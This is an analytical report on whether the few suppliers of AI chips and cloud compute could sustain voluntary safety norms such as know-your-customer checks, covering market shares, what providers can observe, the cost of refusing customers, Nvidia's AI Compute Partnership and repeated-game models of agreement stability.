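# Can a few suppliers of AI chips and computing power coordinate on safety?

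## Who supplies AI compute, and what could a safety norm ask of them?

Training and running an advanced AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. People in the field measure it in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Nearly all of it comes from AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google has its own, called TPUs. Only a handful of companies can make such chips, and not many more can house and power tens of thousands of them.

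Because there are so few suppliers, some researchers and executives want them to find out who their customers are, keep records and turn some customers away, roughly as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out such a scheme in detail, after Microsoft had already called for one. In this version, a government writes the rules and punishes suppliers that ignore them. It is much less clear whether suppliers could do this by agreement among themselves, as a safety norm (a shared rule of conduct meant to reduce harm from AI) that no authority enforces. That depends first on who the suppliers are and what they can see.

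### The supply chain, layer by layer

The AI chip supply chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers need to print the finest patterns on their most advanced chips. It therefore has no other EUV supplier to coordinate with on safety.

The next step is fabrication, in which foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture chips that other companies design. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. TSMC's share was a record for the company, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Other trackers define the market differently. Counterpoint Research had TSMC at 73% in that quarter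 and 75% in the next, as Lahiri reports in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected 44% for the year, using a wider definition that includes companies making their own non-memory chips.

These figures cover chips for phones, cars and laptops as well as AI accelerators. TSMC is more dominant in accelerators, since Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on it. Its leading-edge rivals, Intel and Samsung, both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before it did, in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but those were a laptop processor and a phone chip. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins an accelerator to its memory on a shared base. Zeng puts the capacity target for CoWoS, TSMC's process for doing this, at 125,000 wafers a month.

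The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it fast. Three companies make it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, which adds up to 101%. Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix since then. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion. The estimate is rough because Bernstein based it on Korean export statistics.

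Among companies that design accelerators, Nvidia shipped about 65.5% of the capacity that the five largest delivered in the last quarter of 2025, according to a sponsored graphic on Voronoi, a data visualisation site. Google's share works out at about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei each have 3% to 5%. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, though performance on real workloads does not match peak speed exactly. Broadcom is not listed separately because the chips it co-designs, including Google's TPUs, count under the customer's name. Google is much closer to Nvidia when memory is counted instead of speed. Kim Dong-won of the brokerage KB Securities, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*, forecasts that Nvidia will take 38% of the world's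 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2027 and Google 37%.

The last group of suppliers is the companies that own accelerators and rent them out. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. The research group Epoch AI also counts Meta and Oracle, and estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, and Chinese companies together hold just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

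Ownership is an imperfect guide to how much computing power each company rents out. Meta is included in the total but is not a major cloud company, and the other four keep part of their capacity for themselves. A Samsung executive quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily put the market share of neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators, at about 8% while telling an investor conference not to worry about them. The leading AI developers buy from few sellers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

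| Layer | Serious suppliers | Latest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 1 for EUV: ASML | ASML 100% of EUV machines |
| Fabrication and packaging | 3 at the leading edge: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% of all foundry revenue, Q2 2026 (TrendForce) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% of revenue, Q2 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| Accelerator design | About 6: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei, and Broadcom as co-designer | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% of capacity shipped, Q4 2025 (Voronoi) |
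| Cloud services | 4 large: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle; plus neoclouds | These four and Meta own 71% of AI compute, Q4 2025 (Epoch AI) |

Some companies appear in more than one row, so it is hard to treat "the suppliers" as a single group. Google designs accelerators, rents them out, trains its own Gemini models on them and sells capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. If a cloud company checks its heaviest users, those may include its own AI teams. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight should cover such internal use, so that a company cannot avoid the rules on the grounds that it is not a customer.

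Suppliers at each layer also differ in what they know and when they can act. ASML knows which factory bought a machine. TSMC knows whose design it is making, and Nvidia knows the first buyer of a chip, though not always where the chip ends up. Their control mostly ends after the sale, because a seller cannot recall a chip that has left the country. A cloud company keeps the chip and rents out time on it, and Egan and Heim stress that it can measure how much each customer uses and shut off access at any moment. Proposals for customer checks therefore tend to focus on cloud companies, which outnumber the suppliers at any layer above.

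### Agreements between rivals and conditions on customers

A horizontal agreement is one between competitors at the same layer. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft might agree to verify the identity of anyone who rents more than a certain amount of compute. A vertical condition is a term that a supplier sets for its own customers. Amazon could add the same identity check to its contracts without consulting Google, but customers who dislike the check could then switch to Google. A horizontal agreement prevents customers from avoiding the check this way, as long as every company keeps to it.

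Suppliers can also set conditions for their customers. Nvidia could, in principle, sell only to cloud companies that promise to check their own customers. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, proposed that the US government take a similar approach and allow advanced chips to be sold only to buyers who accept minimum standards. Nvidia, with two-thirds of the market, could attempt this by contract, but its position is weaker than its share suggests. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025, and two of them, Google and Amazon, also design their own chips.

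If a customer breaks the terms of a contract like these, the supplier can suspend the account or sue. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could write rules about AI development into their terms of service and enforce them without a regulator. The suppliers' promises to one another, however, are "without binding enforcement". If Google quietly relaxed its checks to win a large customer, Amazon and Microsoft could protest, tell the press or relax their own checks in turn, but no court or agency would fine Google for leaving the agreement.

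Government rules such as export controls bind each supplier regardless of what the others do, and a supplier that violates them faces penalties. But there is no penalty for breaking the agreement itself. The suppliers could sign a contract with each other that imposes fines for violations, but a court may refuse to enforce a contract in which competitors restrict their own sales, and competition law may forbid it outright.

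### What a compute provider can do and see

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They had government regulation in mind, with the provider as an intermediary between the regulator and the AI developer. But providers can do much of this work without a regulator, and for a voluntary norm the interesting question is how much they can see in each role.

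As a securer, a compute provider protects the models and data on its machines from theft. It guards the building, updates the firmware, keeps customers' work separate and runs the firewalls. It can observe its own premises, hardware and network, but not how the customer trains its staff, and the customer decides who gets access to what. Heim and colleagues judge the usual precautions good enough against most opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. A common standard that protected against those groups too would probably be the easiest norm to win support for, since customers already want their models protected.

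Compute providers already keep records because they have to bill customers. They record the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, which hardware the customer ordered, and how many hours it ran. Most also log power draw and the traffic between machines to keep the data centre running properly. A customer can fake much of the identity data, but chip-hours are very hard to fake because the provider counts them itself. By design, the provider keeps no record of the customer's code, training data or model settings.

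Verification means checking the customer's claims against what the provider can measure, which is limited. A provider can confirm a customer's identity with enough effort, and it can add up the compute the customer has used. It can also make a fair guess at the kind of work under way, because a large training run in 2024 had a recognisable profile: tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant load, regular patterns of communication among them, and little traffic to the outside.

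On the accuracy of such guesses, Heim and colleagues cite Weiss and colleagues (2022), who trained classifiers on more than 3,000 accelerator workloads and told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. Researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves on a small range of hardware, whereas a cloud company's customers are far more varied. An error rate of 5% is also high when each false alarm means accusing a paying customer. Someone who wants to disguise a training run can alter its profile, though this probably reduces performance. Reinforcement learning is also now a substantial part of training, and during it the model spends much of its time generating output, which looks much like ordinary use from the outside. This likely makes classification harder now than it was in 2024.

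To check whether a customer ran a particular safety test or left certain biological data out of the training set, a provider would have to look at code and data that it has promised not to look at. Confidential computing might make such checks possible, because the hardware can confirm chosen facts about a workload without revealing anything else. Some governance designs rely on hardware-based checks of this kind.

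Finally, the provider acts as an enforcer by responding to what it has found. It controls the machines, so it can close an account, cut the customer's allocation or halt a suspicious workload until someone explains it. Heim and colleagues rate action against an account as highly feasible and already common. In 2024, a provider could not act against a particular model without looking inside the customer's work, because it had no other way to know which model was running.

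A norm among cloud companies can require them to check who a customer is and how much compute it uses, and to refuse service if the answers are unacceptable. The companies would have to trust the customer or an outside evaluator on whether the resulting model is safe.

### How many chips a large run takes

The amount of compute is what a provider can measure best, and the arithmetic is short:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

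Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend a good part of any run waiting for data, so the fraction is well below one.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips if it lasts 90 days, or half as many if it lasts twice as long. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs at this level, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, and 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% utilisation. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip delivers roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, or about one 32,000th of the run.

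The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would need around 60,000 H100s, assuming 90 days and 34% utilisation. Under those assumptions, the formula gives about 38,000 chips at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so their figure implies a considerably slower chip, at about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. To apply one threshold consistently, suppliers would have to agree on what speed and utilisation to assume. Otherwise, they could disagree about whether the same order exceeds it.

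They would also have to decide what to count. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips a customer has rented by their speed, an assumed utilisation and the rental period, all of which the provider has on file. This gives an upper limit on the size of any single training run, since the customer may have spent the time training several small models or serving an existing one. Developers also run experiments before the final run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times the compute of that run. A provider that wants a tighter estimate can read the chips' performance counters, or infer activity from power draw and memory traffic.

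In early 2024, when Heim and colleagues wrote, developers trained frontier models on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, so a cluster of 32,000 H100s was large. The world's stock has since passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and a cluster that size is now about 0.2% of the total. A norm with a trigger still set at 10²⁶ would have to include a fair number of neoclouds as well as the four large companies in the table. Raising the trigger would keep the group small, but it would leave out runs that governments, two or three years ago, considered worth knowing about.

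### A know-your-customer check, step by step

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where the law makes banks verify who their clients are and who owns them. Suppose that a company nobody has heard of asks a cloud provider for 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Under the scheme of Egan and Heim, with 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold, the check would go roughly like this:

1. The provider converts the order into FLOP, sees that it reaches the threshold and starts the check before it grants access. It will usually have notice, since orders of this size go through a sales team. If a customer buys bit by bit instead, the provider sets itself warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cuts access at 100% if the check is still incomplete.
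2. The customer supplies its company papers: proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members.
3. It names its key staff and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. For each person the provider takes the full name with any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document.
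4. The provider compares all this with government registers, at home and abroad.
5. The customer explains in outline what it wants the compute for. If it plans to sublet any of it, the provider looks into the subtenants.
6. The provider compares the customer with a high-risk profile. Warning signs include a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List (companies that face special export restrictions), strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. In this scheme the provider reports a match to the government.
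7. The provider grants or refuses access, files its reasons and goes on watching usage. A customer that said it would only serve an existing model, and whose cluster then behaves as if it were training a new one, gets a second look.

Identity is easy to check because any company that can pay for such an order has a bank, and the bank has already asked for most of the same papers. Purpose is harder to check because the provider has only the customer's statement and rough clues from the hardware. Without a government in the scheme, there is also no obvious recipient for the report in step 6. The provider could still refuse the customer, since the sanctions list and the Entity List are public, but it would have to decide by itself how to treat vaguer signs such as unclear funding.

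A customer can evade the whole procedure by training a model for about 22 days at each of four providers, moving the saved model from one to the next. Each provider sees 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the 50% warning. Bankers use the term structuring for a similar trick, in which clients split a deposit to stay under the $10,000 at which the bank must file a report. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers monitor the rate of use as well as the total, since using 32,000 chips at once is conspicuous even for three weeks. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about their customers. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists, and they warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors.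 A vertical condition, however strict, does not help here because no single provider can see the whole training run.

The other weak point is the provider itself. Egan and Heim ask how even a regulator would notice that a cloud company was doing its checks badly, since the company knows so much more about its own systems. A competitor is hardly better placed. Banking offers a discouraging precedent. US banks had a legal duty to report under the Bank Secrecy Act, but regulators did not enforce it from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Cloud companies under a private agreement would not even have a legal duty to check, so they would need their own reason to keep doing it.

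## What does a supplier gain or lose by keeping a safety norm?

A supplier that keeps a safety norm loses money mainly when it turns down a sale, and how much it loses depends on who else wants the chips. Checks also take time and staff, and some customers dislike them. In return, the supplier may face fewer lawsuits and lighter regulation, and it may help prevent a disaster that would hurt its own business. Competitors that did nothing also get many of these benefits.

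### What it costs to refuse a customer

Suppose that a cloud company has 10,000 accelerators and a customer offers $3.00 an hour for each. The figures are illustrative, though cloud companies do typically charge a few dollars an hour per chip, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. A year has 8,760 hours, so the contract is worth about $263 million a year. If the company refuses the customer on safety grounds, it loses the difference between that and whatever it can get instead:

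cost of refusal = number of chips × hours × (price refused − price obtained)

If the next buyer pays $2.80, the company loses 20 cents on each of 87.6 million chip-hours, or about $17.5 million a year. If there is no other buyer and the chips stand idle, it loses the whole $263 million, less some savings on electricity. A gap between customers costs $720,000 a day, so a 24-day gap costs about as much as a full year at the lower price.

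In late 2026 the market was much closer to the first case than to the second. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction.

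Nvidia had more orders than chips. In August, Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling in the next year but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2* (2026). If she meant a doubling of sales, Nvidia could turn away about 15% of the demand and still sell everything it can make. It could therefore refuse a fairly large customer without losing sales, but not the AI developers as a group, which Kress expected to bring in about a quarter of its business (Fortune, 2026). By November, Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to 75%, and demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

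Nearly all of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which wants investors to believe that demand is strong, and customers may exaggerate their forecasts when they fear a shortage. But Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to components and manufacturing capacity, which suggests that it expects to sell the chips.

Even when chips are scarce, some can be sold in only one country. Nvidia designed its H20 for China to comply with US export rules, and when Washington tightened those rules in April 2025, it had no other buyers for the chips. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025).

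The shortage may also end. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, predicted in August 2026 that in two years neoclouds would sell for less than the valuations at which they were then raising money. If supply catches up with demand, as he expects, the cost of refusal in the example rises from $17.5 million towards $263 million, and a norm adopted during the shortage could become much more expensive to keep.

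Scarcity also gives suppliers a motive to abuse a norm. If a customer pays $1.50 per chip-hour under an old contract and the market rate has reached $3.00, the cloud company would earn an extra $131 million a year on 10,000 chips by replacing that customer. It could cite a safety violation as its reason for ending the contract, so customers will want to know who decides what counts as a violation.

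### Checks, delays and distrust

Paperwork costs little compared with the orders it applies to. At the same illustrative price of $3.00 per GPU-hour, the order of 32,000 H100s for 90 days described earlier is worth about $207 million. Even a $1 million customer check would add only about 0.5% to that.

Delay costs more. If those chips sit idle for two weeks while someone approves the customer, the provider loses about $32 million in rent. It can avoid this by starting the check during contract negotiations, but a customer in a hurry may still prefer a competitor that asks fewer questions. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to grow from three gigawatts of capacity to eight during 2026, and at that pace of growth a slow provider quickly loses market share.

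Customers also have good reason to dislike the questions. An AI developer that explains how it will use the compute reveals something about its next model, perhaps to a supplier that builds its own models.

### What a supplier gets in return

If a customer causes harm, a supplier that has checked its customers can show a court that it took care. But the same records can also count against it. If the supplier noted that a customer's funding was unclear and rented out the chips anyway, a claimant can use that note as evidence. A supplier that never asked can say it did not know, but this excuse gets weaker as more of the industry adopts the checks, because a court may then ask why this supplier did not.

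Export controls already create a legal risk of this kind. A Senate letter of 11 November 2026 cited reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024 (Observer, *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings*, 2026). The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed and that the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. An investigation burdens the supplier as well as the customer, though it does not establish wrongdoing. Later in November, Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls and said the company was recruiting a chief compliance officer (Business Today, *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*). President Trump publicly called on Nvidia to continue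 its internal investigation of export-control compliance (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). Earlier and better checks on customers might have spared Nvidia some of this burden.

Suppliers may also hope that good conduct will keep legislators from writing harsher rules, but no supplier can achieve this alone. If a neocloud rents chips to a terrorist group, Amazon will probably face the same new rules as other suppliers, however careful its own checks were. A company can more easily keep the benefits of a good reputation to itself. Those benefits are probably greatest for hyperscalers, which also sell to banks, hospitals and governments.

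The largest possible gain from keeping a safety norm is preventing a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost a supplier $10 billion in lawsuits, new rules and lost sales. A refusal that costs $17.5 million then pays for itself if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than about 0.18 percentage points. If the refused chips would stand idle, the refusal costs more and must lower the probability by more than about 2.6 points. For Nvidia, $10 billion may be far too low. The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* cites Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, who reckons that reports alone of Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI took roughly $250 billion off its market value in July.

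A refusal lowers the probability of harm only if the customer cannot get the chips elsewhere. If Google serves whoever Amazon turns away, Amazon loses $17.5 million without reducing the risk. Even if all suppliers refuse, most of the harm they prevent would have fallen on people outside the industry, so suppliers that count only their own losses will check customers less than the public would want.

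### Who has the most to lose

The balance differs by layer. The table gives a rough judgement, based on what each kind of company sells and to whom.

| Supplier | Cost of refusing a customer | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | High per sale, because a few chipmakers buy very expensive machines; no EUV rival can take the sale | Less trouble over export controls; otherwise small, because the company is far from any harm |
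| Chip designer | Low while orders exceed supply; higher if large customers switch to their own chips | Less trouble over export controls |
| Hyperscaler | Low, because other customers or its own AI teams can use the chips | Reputation and protection from lawsuits |
| Neocloud | Up to most of its revenue, if one customer fills the data centre | Some protection from lawsuits, though a small company has less to lose in one |

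Neoclouds are in the most awkward position. They often rent to a few large customers, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, has a five-year, $1.32 billion contract with a single unnamed AI developer. Sharon AI could check such a customer thoroughly at little expense, but it could hardly afford to refuse it. Debt makes refusing a customer even harder. CoreWeave has about $35 billion of debt, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026), although Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, which reduces the financial harm of losing a customer.

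### Suppliers with a stake in the outcome

Through a customer check, Google's cloud business would learn how much compute Anthropic wants and roughly what for, which would be useful to the Google teams that build the competing Gemini models. Google could also use a safety rule as an excuse to slow a rival down. It could keep its cloud business and Gemini teams apart, but Anthropic would have to trust that it had. Google might also overlook a problem at Anthropic that it would not excuse in a company it had no financial ties to, because it earns rent from Anthropic and owns shares in it.

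Nvidia's conflict comes from its investments in its own customers. It holds $99 billion in shares of companies that buy its chips, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*. The same article cites an analysis by The Information that found Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds and other large customers by July. Nvidia's own figures for 25 October include guarantees of up to $118 billion, on which it had paid nothing by that date, and another $32 billion in agreements with neoclouds.

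Up to $105 billion of Nvidia's guarantees support one campus in Ohio, where OpenAI is to lease space for 20 years. With limited exceptions, the campus will host only Nvidia equipment, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026). If Nvidia stopped supplying OpenAI on safety grounds, OpenAI would have little equipment to install there. If OpenAI then stopped paying rent, Nvidia might have to pay it on OpenAI's behalf, in addition to losing the sales.

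Nvidia also rents compute from neoclouds, partly to develop its own AI models. A neocloud that applied the same checks to every customer would sometimes have to investigate Nvidia, which also sells it chips, owns some of its shares and guarantees its lease.

### Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership

In the summer of 2026 Nvidia reportedly tried to use contracts to control which customers could rent its chips from other companies. Its reasons were commercial, but suppliers could use the same kind of contract to uphold a safety norm.

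Neoclouds have to spend billions of dollars on chips and buildings before they have enough customers, and lenders usually want one large customer to guarantee most of the capacity. In July Nvidia offered, through its AI Compute Partnership, to rent some of a data centre's capacity itself if the neocloud could not find anyone else, which made it easier for the neocloud to borrow. In exchange, Nvidia would receive a share of the rent. The first partners were Sharon AI, with up to 40,000 GPUs, and another Australian company, Firmus, with up to 170,000 on a campus in Indonesia, according to Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale*. By 26 July Nvidia had made $36 billion of commitments, typically for six years.

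According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Nvidia and the neocloud would agree on an hourly rate that covered the neocloud's costs, and Nvidia would take 50% of anything above it. If that rate were $2.00, a chip rented at $3.00 would bring Nvidia 50 cents an hour. Turning down the $3.00 customer for one who pays $2.80 would cost Nvidia and the neocloud 10 cents an hour each. If nobody rented the chip, Nvidia would pay for whatever capacity it had guaranteed. An arrangement like this makes refusing customers cheaper for the neocloud, because Nvidia bears part of the cost.

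According to the same sources, Nvidia told some neoclouds that they could rent the chips only to customers it had approved. It also preferred several smaller AI companies to one large customer. The report gives no reason for this preference, but it may be commercial, since small companies are less able to bargain over prices or design their own chips. Some of the neoclouds resisted, saying they should be free to choose their own customers. Nvidia employees told current and potential customers that the programme might attract antitrust scrutiny, and that it was a sensitive question how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business.

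The sources said Nvidia then paused some of the deals in the second half of August, less than two months after the announcement. The Wall Street Journal could not find out why. Nvidia denied the report, saying that the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Its published statement did not mention customer approval. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* notes that the report did not claim Nvidia had abandoned the programme, so both accounts could be true.

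Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* reports that the programme still existed in November, when the commitments stood at $32 billion. The fall from $36 billion is weak evidence of a pause, because Nvidia's commitment shrinks whenever a neocloud rents capacity to someone else. Kress stressed that the commitments would take effect only if a neocloud found its own financing and got the equipment running, and she said Nvidia was looking hard at which companies to help. These conditions were financial and did not include safety.

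If the report is accurate, a supplier with about two-thirds of the accelerator market met resistance when it tried to decide whom its customers could serve, even though it was offering those customers billions of dollars in guarantees. A safety condition that came without money might meet more resistance. But the neoclouds were objecting to a supplier that wanted a private veto over their business and half of their extra revenue. They might accept a published rule that turned away only a few dangerous customers, especially if their competitors had to follow it too.

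### What suppliers say about restraint

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued against more regulation of AI and has said that America should not restrict China's access to US-made chips, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*. He resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned eleven days later. Nvidia has an obvious interest in keeping its access to Chinese customers. It shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, and the H20 write-off showed how much a sudden restriction can cost. That interest does not make Huang's arguments wrong, but it makes him unlikely to volunteer for a norm that would turn those customers away.

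Microsoft has spoken in favour of restraint, but its 2023 call for customer checks was part of a proposal for government regulation that would have required the same checks of its competitors. Microsoft would then have had little reason to fear losing customers to Amazon over identity checks.

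## Does having few suppliers make an agreement stable?

Without a government rule, Microsoft would have to trust Amazon to keep its word. Amazon has a reason to do so if it would lose more later by breaking the agreement than it would gain now. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what the others did before. Most of the research concerns price cartels, whose members also can't enforce their agreements in court.

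### A threat instead of a fine

Suppose each supplier earns C per period while everyone keeps the agreement, where a period is the time the others need to notice a defection and respond. A supplier that defects earns a larger amount, D, for one period. The agreement then collapses, and each supplier earns P, which is less than C, in every period after that.

Money next period counts for less than money now. The discount factor δ (delta) is the value today of one dollar next period. At an interest rate of 10% per period, δ is 1/1.10, or about 0.91. A supplier then compares two streams of income:

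keeping the agreement: C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

defecting: D + δP + δ²P + … = D + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as defecting if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

The numerator is the gain from one period of defection, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in each period after the agreement collapses. An agreement can therefore survive if its members are patient enough, and they need less patience when the gain from defection is small or the loss after a collapse is large.

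*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, applies this condition to n equal firms that sell the same product at the same cost. While the cartel holds, each firm earns 1/n of the total profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and the price war that follows reduces everyone's profit to zero. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ must be at least 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. Equivalently, two firms can sustain a cartel at interest rates of up to 100% per period, three at up to 50% and ten at up to about 11%. Smaller cartels are easier to sustain in this model because each firm has a larger share of the profit to lose and fewer rivals to take customers from.

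Real markets seem less favourable to coordination than this. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) examines merger cases to find out where the European Commission expected firms to coordinate without an explicit agreement. The Commission rarely expected it, and did so mostly in markets with two firms of similar size. These cases show only what a regulator believed about tacit coordination, and compute suppliers could discuss safety openly if the law let them. Explicit agreements have held among more than two firms, including a price cartel of memory-chip makers. Still, no layer of the AI supply chain consists of two equal companies. High-bandwidth memory comes closest, with SK Hynix and Samsung well ahead of Micron.

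### Refusing a customer is not like fixing a price

A cartel raises its members' profits, so they always have something to lose if it collapses. Suppliers that follow a safety norm, however, must turn away paying customers, and their only gain is less harm. The following model and its numbers were invented for this report as an illustration.

A supplier that serves a risky customer earns R more per period than it could earn from the same chips otherwise. Serving the customer also costs the n suppliers a total of T per period in expected lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales. They share T equally, no matter which of them serves the customer.

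If everyone refuses, nobody gains or loses, so C = 0. A supplier that defects receives R and bears its share of the harm, so D = R − T/n. After a collapse all suppliers compete for the customer and each wins it one time in n, so on average P = (R − T)/n. Putting these into the condition gives

δ ≥ (n − T/R) / (n − 1)

If T is 1.5 times R, three suppliers need a δ of at least 0.75 and ten need at least 0.94. If T is smaller than R, the right-hand side is above 1, so no amount of patience is enough. The suppliers would then earn more after a collapse than under the norm, so the threat of a collapse would not deter them. This can happen even if the customer is extremely dangerous to the public, because T includes only the harm that suppliers bear themselves.

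The table shows the lowest δ at which the agreement holds.

| Number of suppliers | Price cartel | Norm, T = 1.1R | Norm, T = 1.5R | Norm, T = 2R | Norm, T = 3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

A zero means each supplier would refuse the customer even if it expected no retaliation, because its own share of the harm is at least as large as the revenue. Having fewer suppliers always helps, but it helps little when T is barely above R. Three suppliers with T at 1.1R need more patience than ten suppliers with T at 2R. A norm can also be easier to sustain than a cartel. With T at 2R, three suppliers need a patience of only 0.50 to sustain the norm, compared with 0.67 to fix prices.

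The ratio of T to R can change quickly. During a shortage, R is small because another customer is waiting. In the earlier example of 10,000 accelerators, R was $17.5 million a year, so T would be 1.5R if the expected harm to suppliers were about $26 million. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, R rises to as much as $263 million, and the same harm would make T as little as a tenth of R.

A monopolist refuses to sell whenever T exceeds R, and it needs no agreement to do so. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so it can refuse to sell them, but it may have no reason to because it would probably bear little of the harm.

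### Unequal suppliers

Compute suppliers differ greatly in size, and the smaller ones are harder to keep in an agreement. If a supplier has a share s of the business and bears the same share of the harm, the condition for it to stay in is δ ≥ (1 − sT/R)/(1 − s). When T is 1.5R, a supplier with a 65% share, about Nvidia's share of accelerators, needs a δ of only 0.07, while one with 5%, like AMD, needs 0.97.

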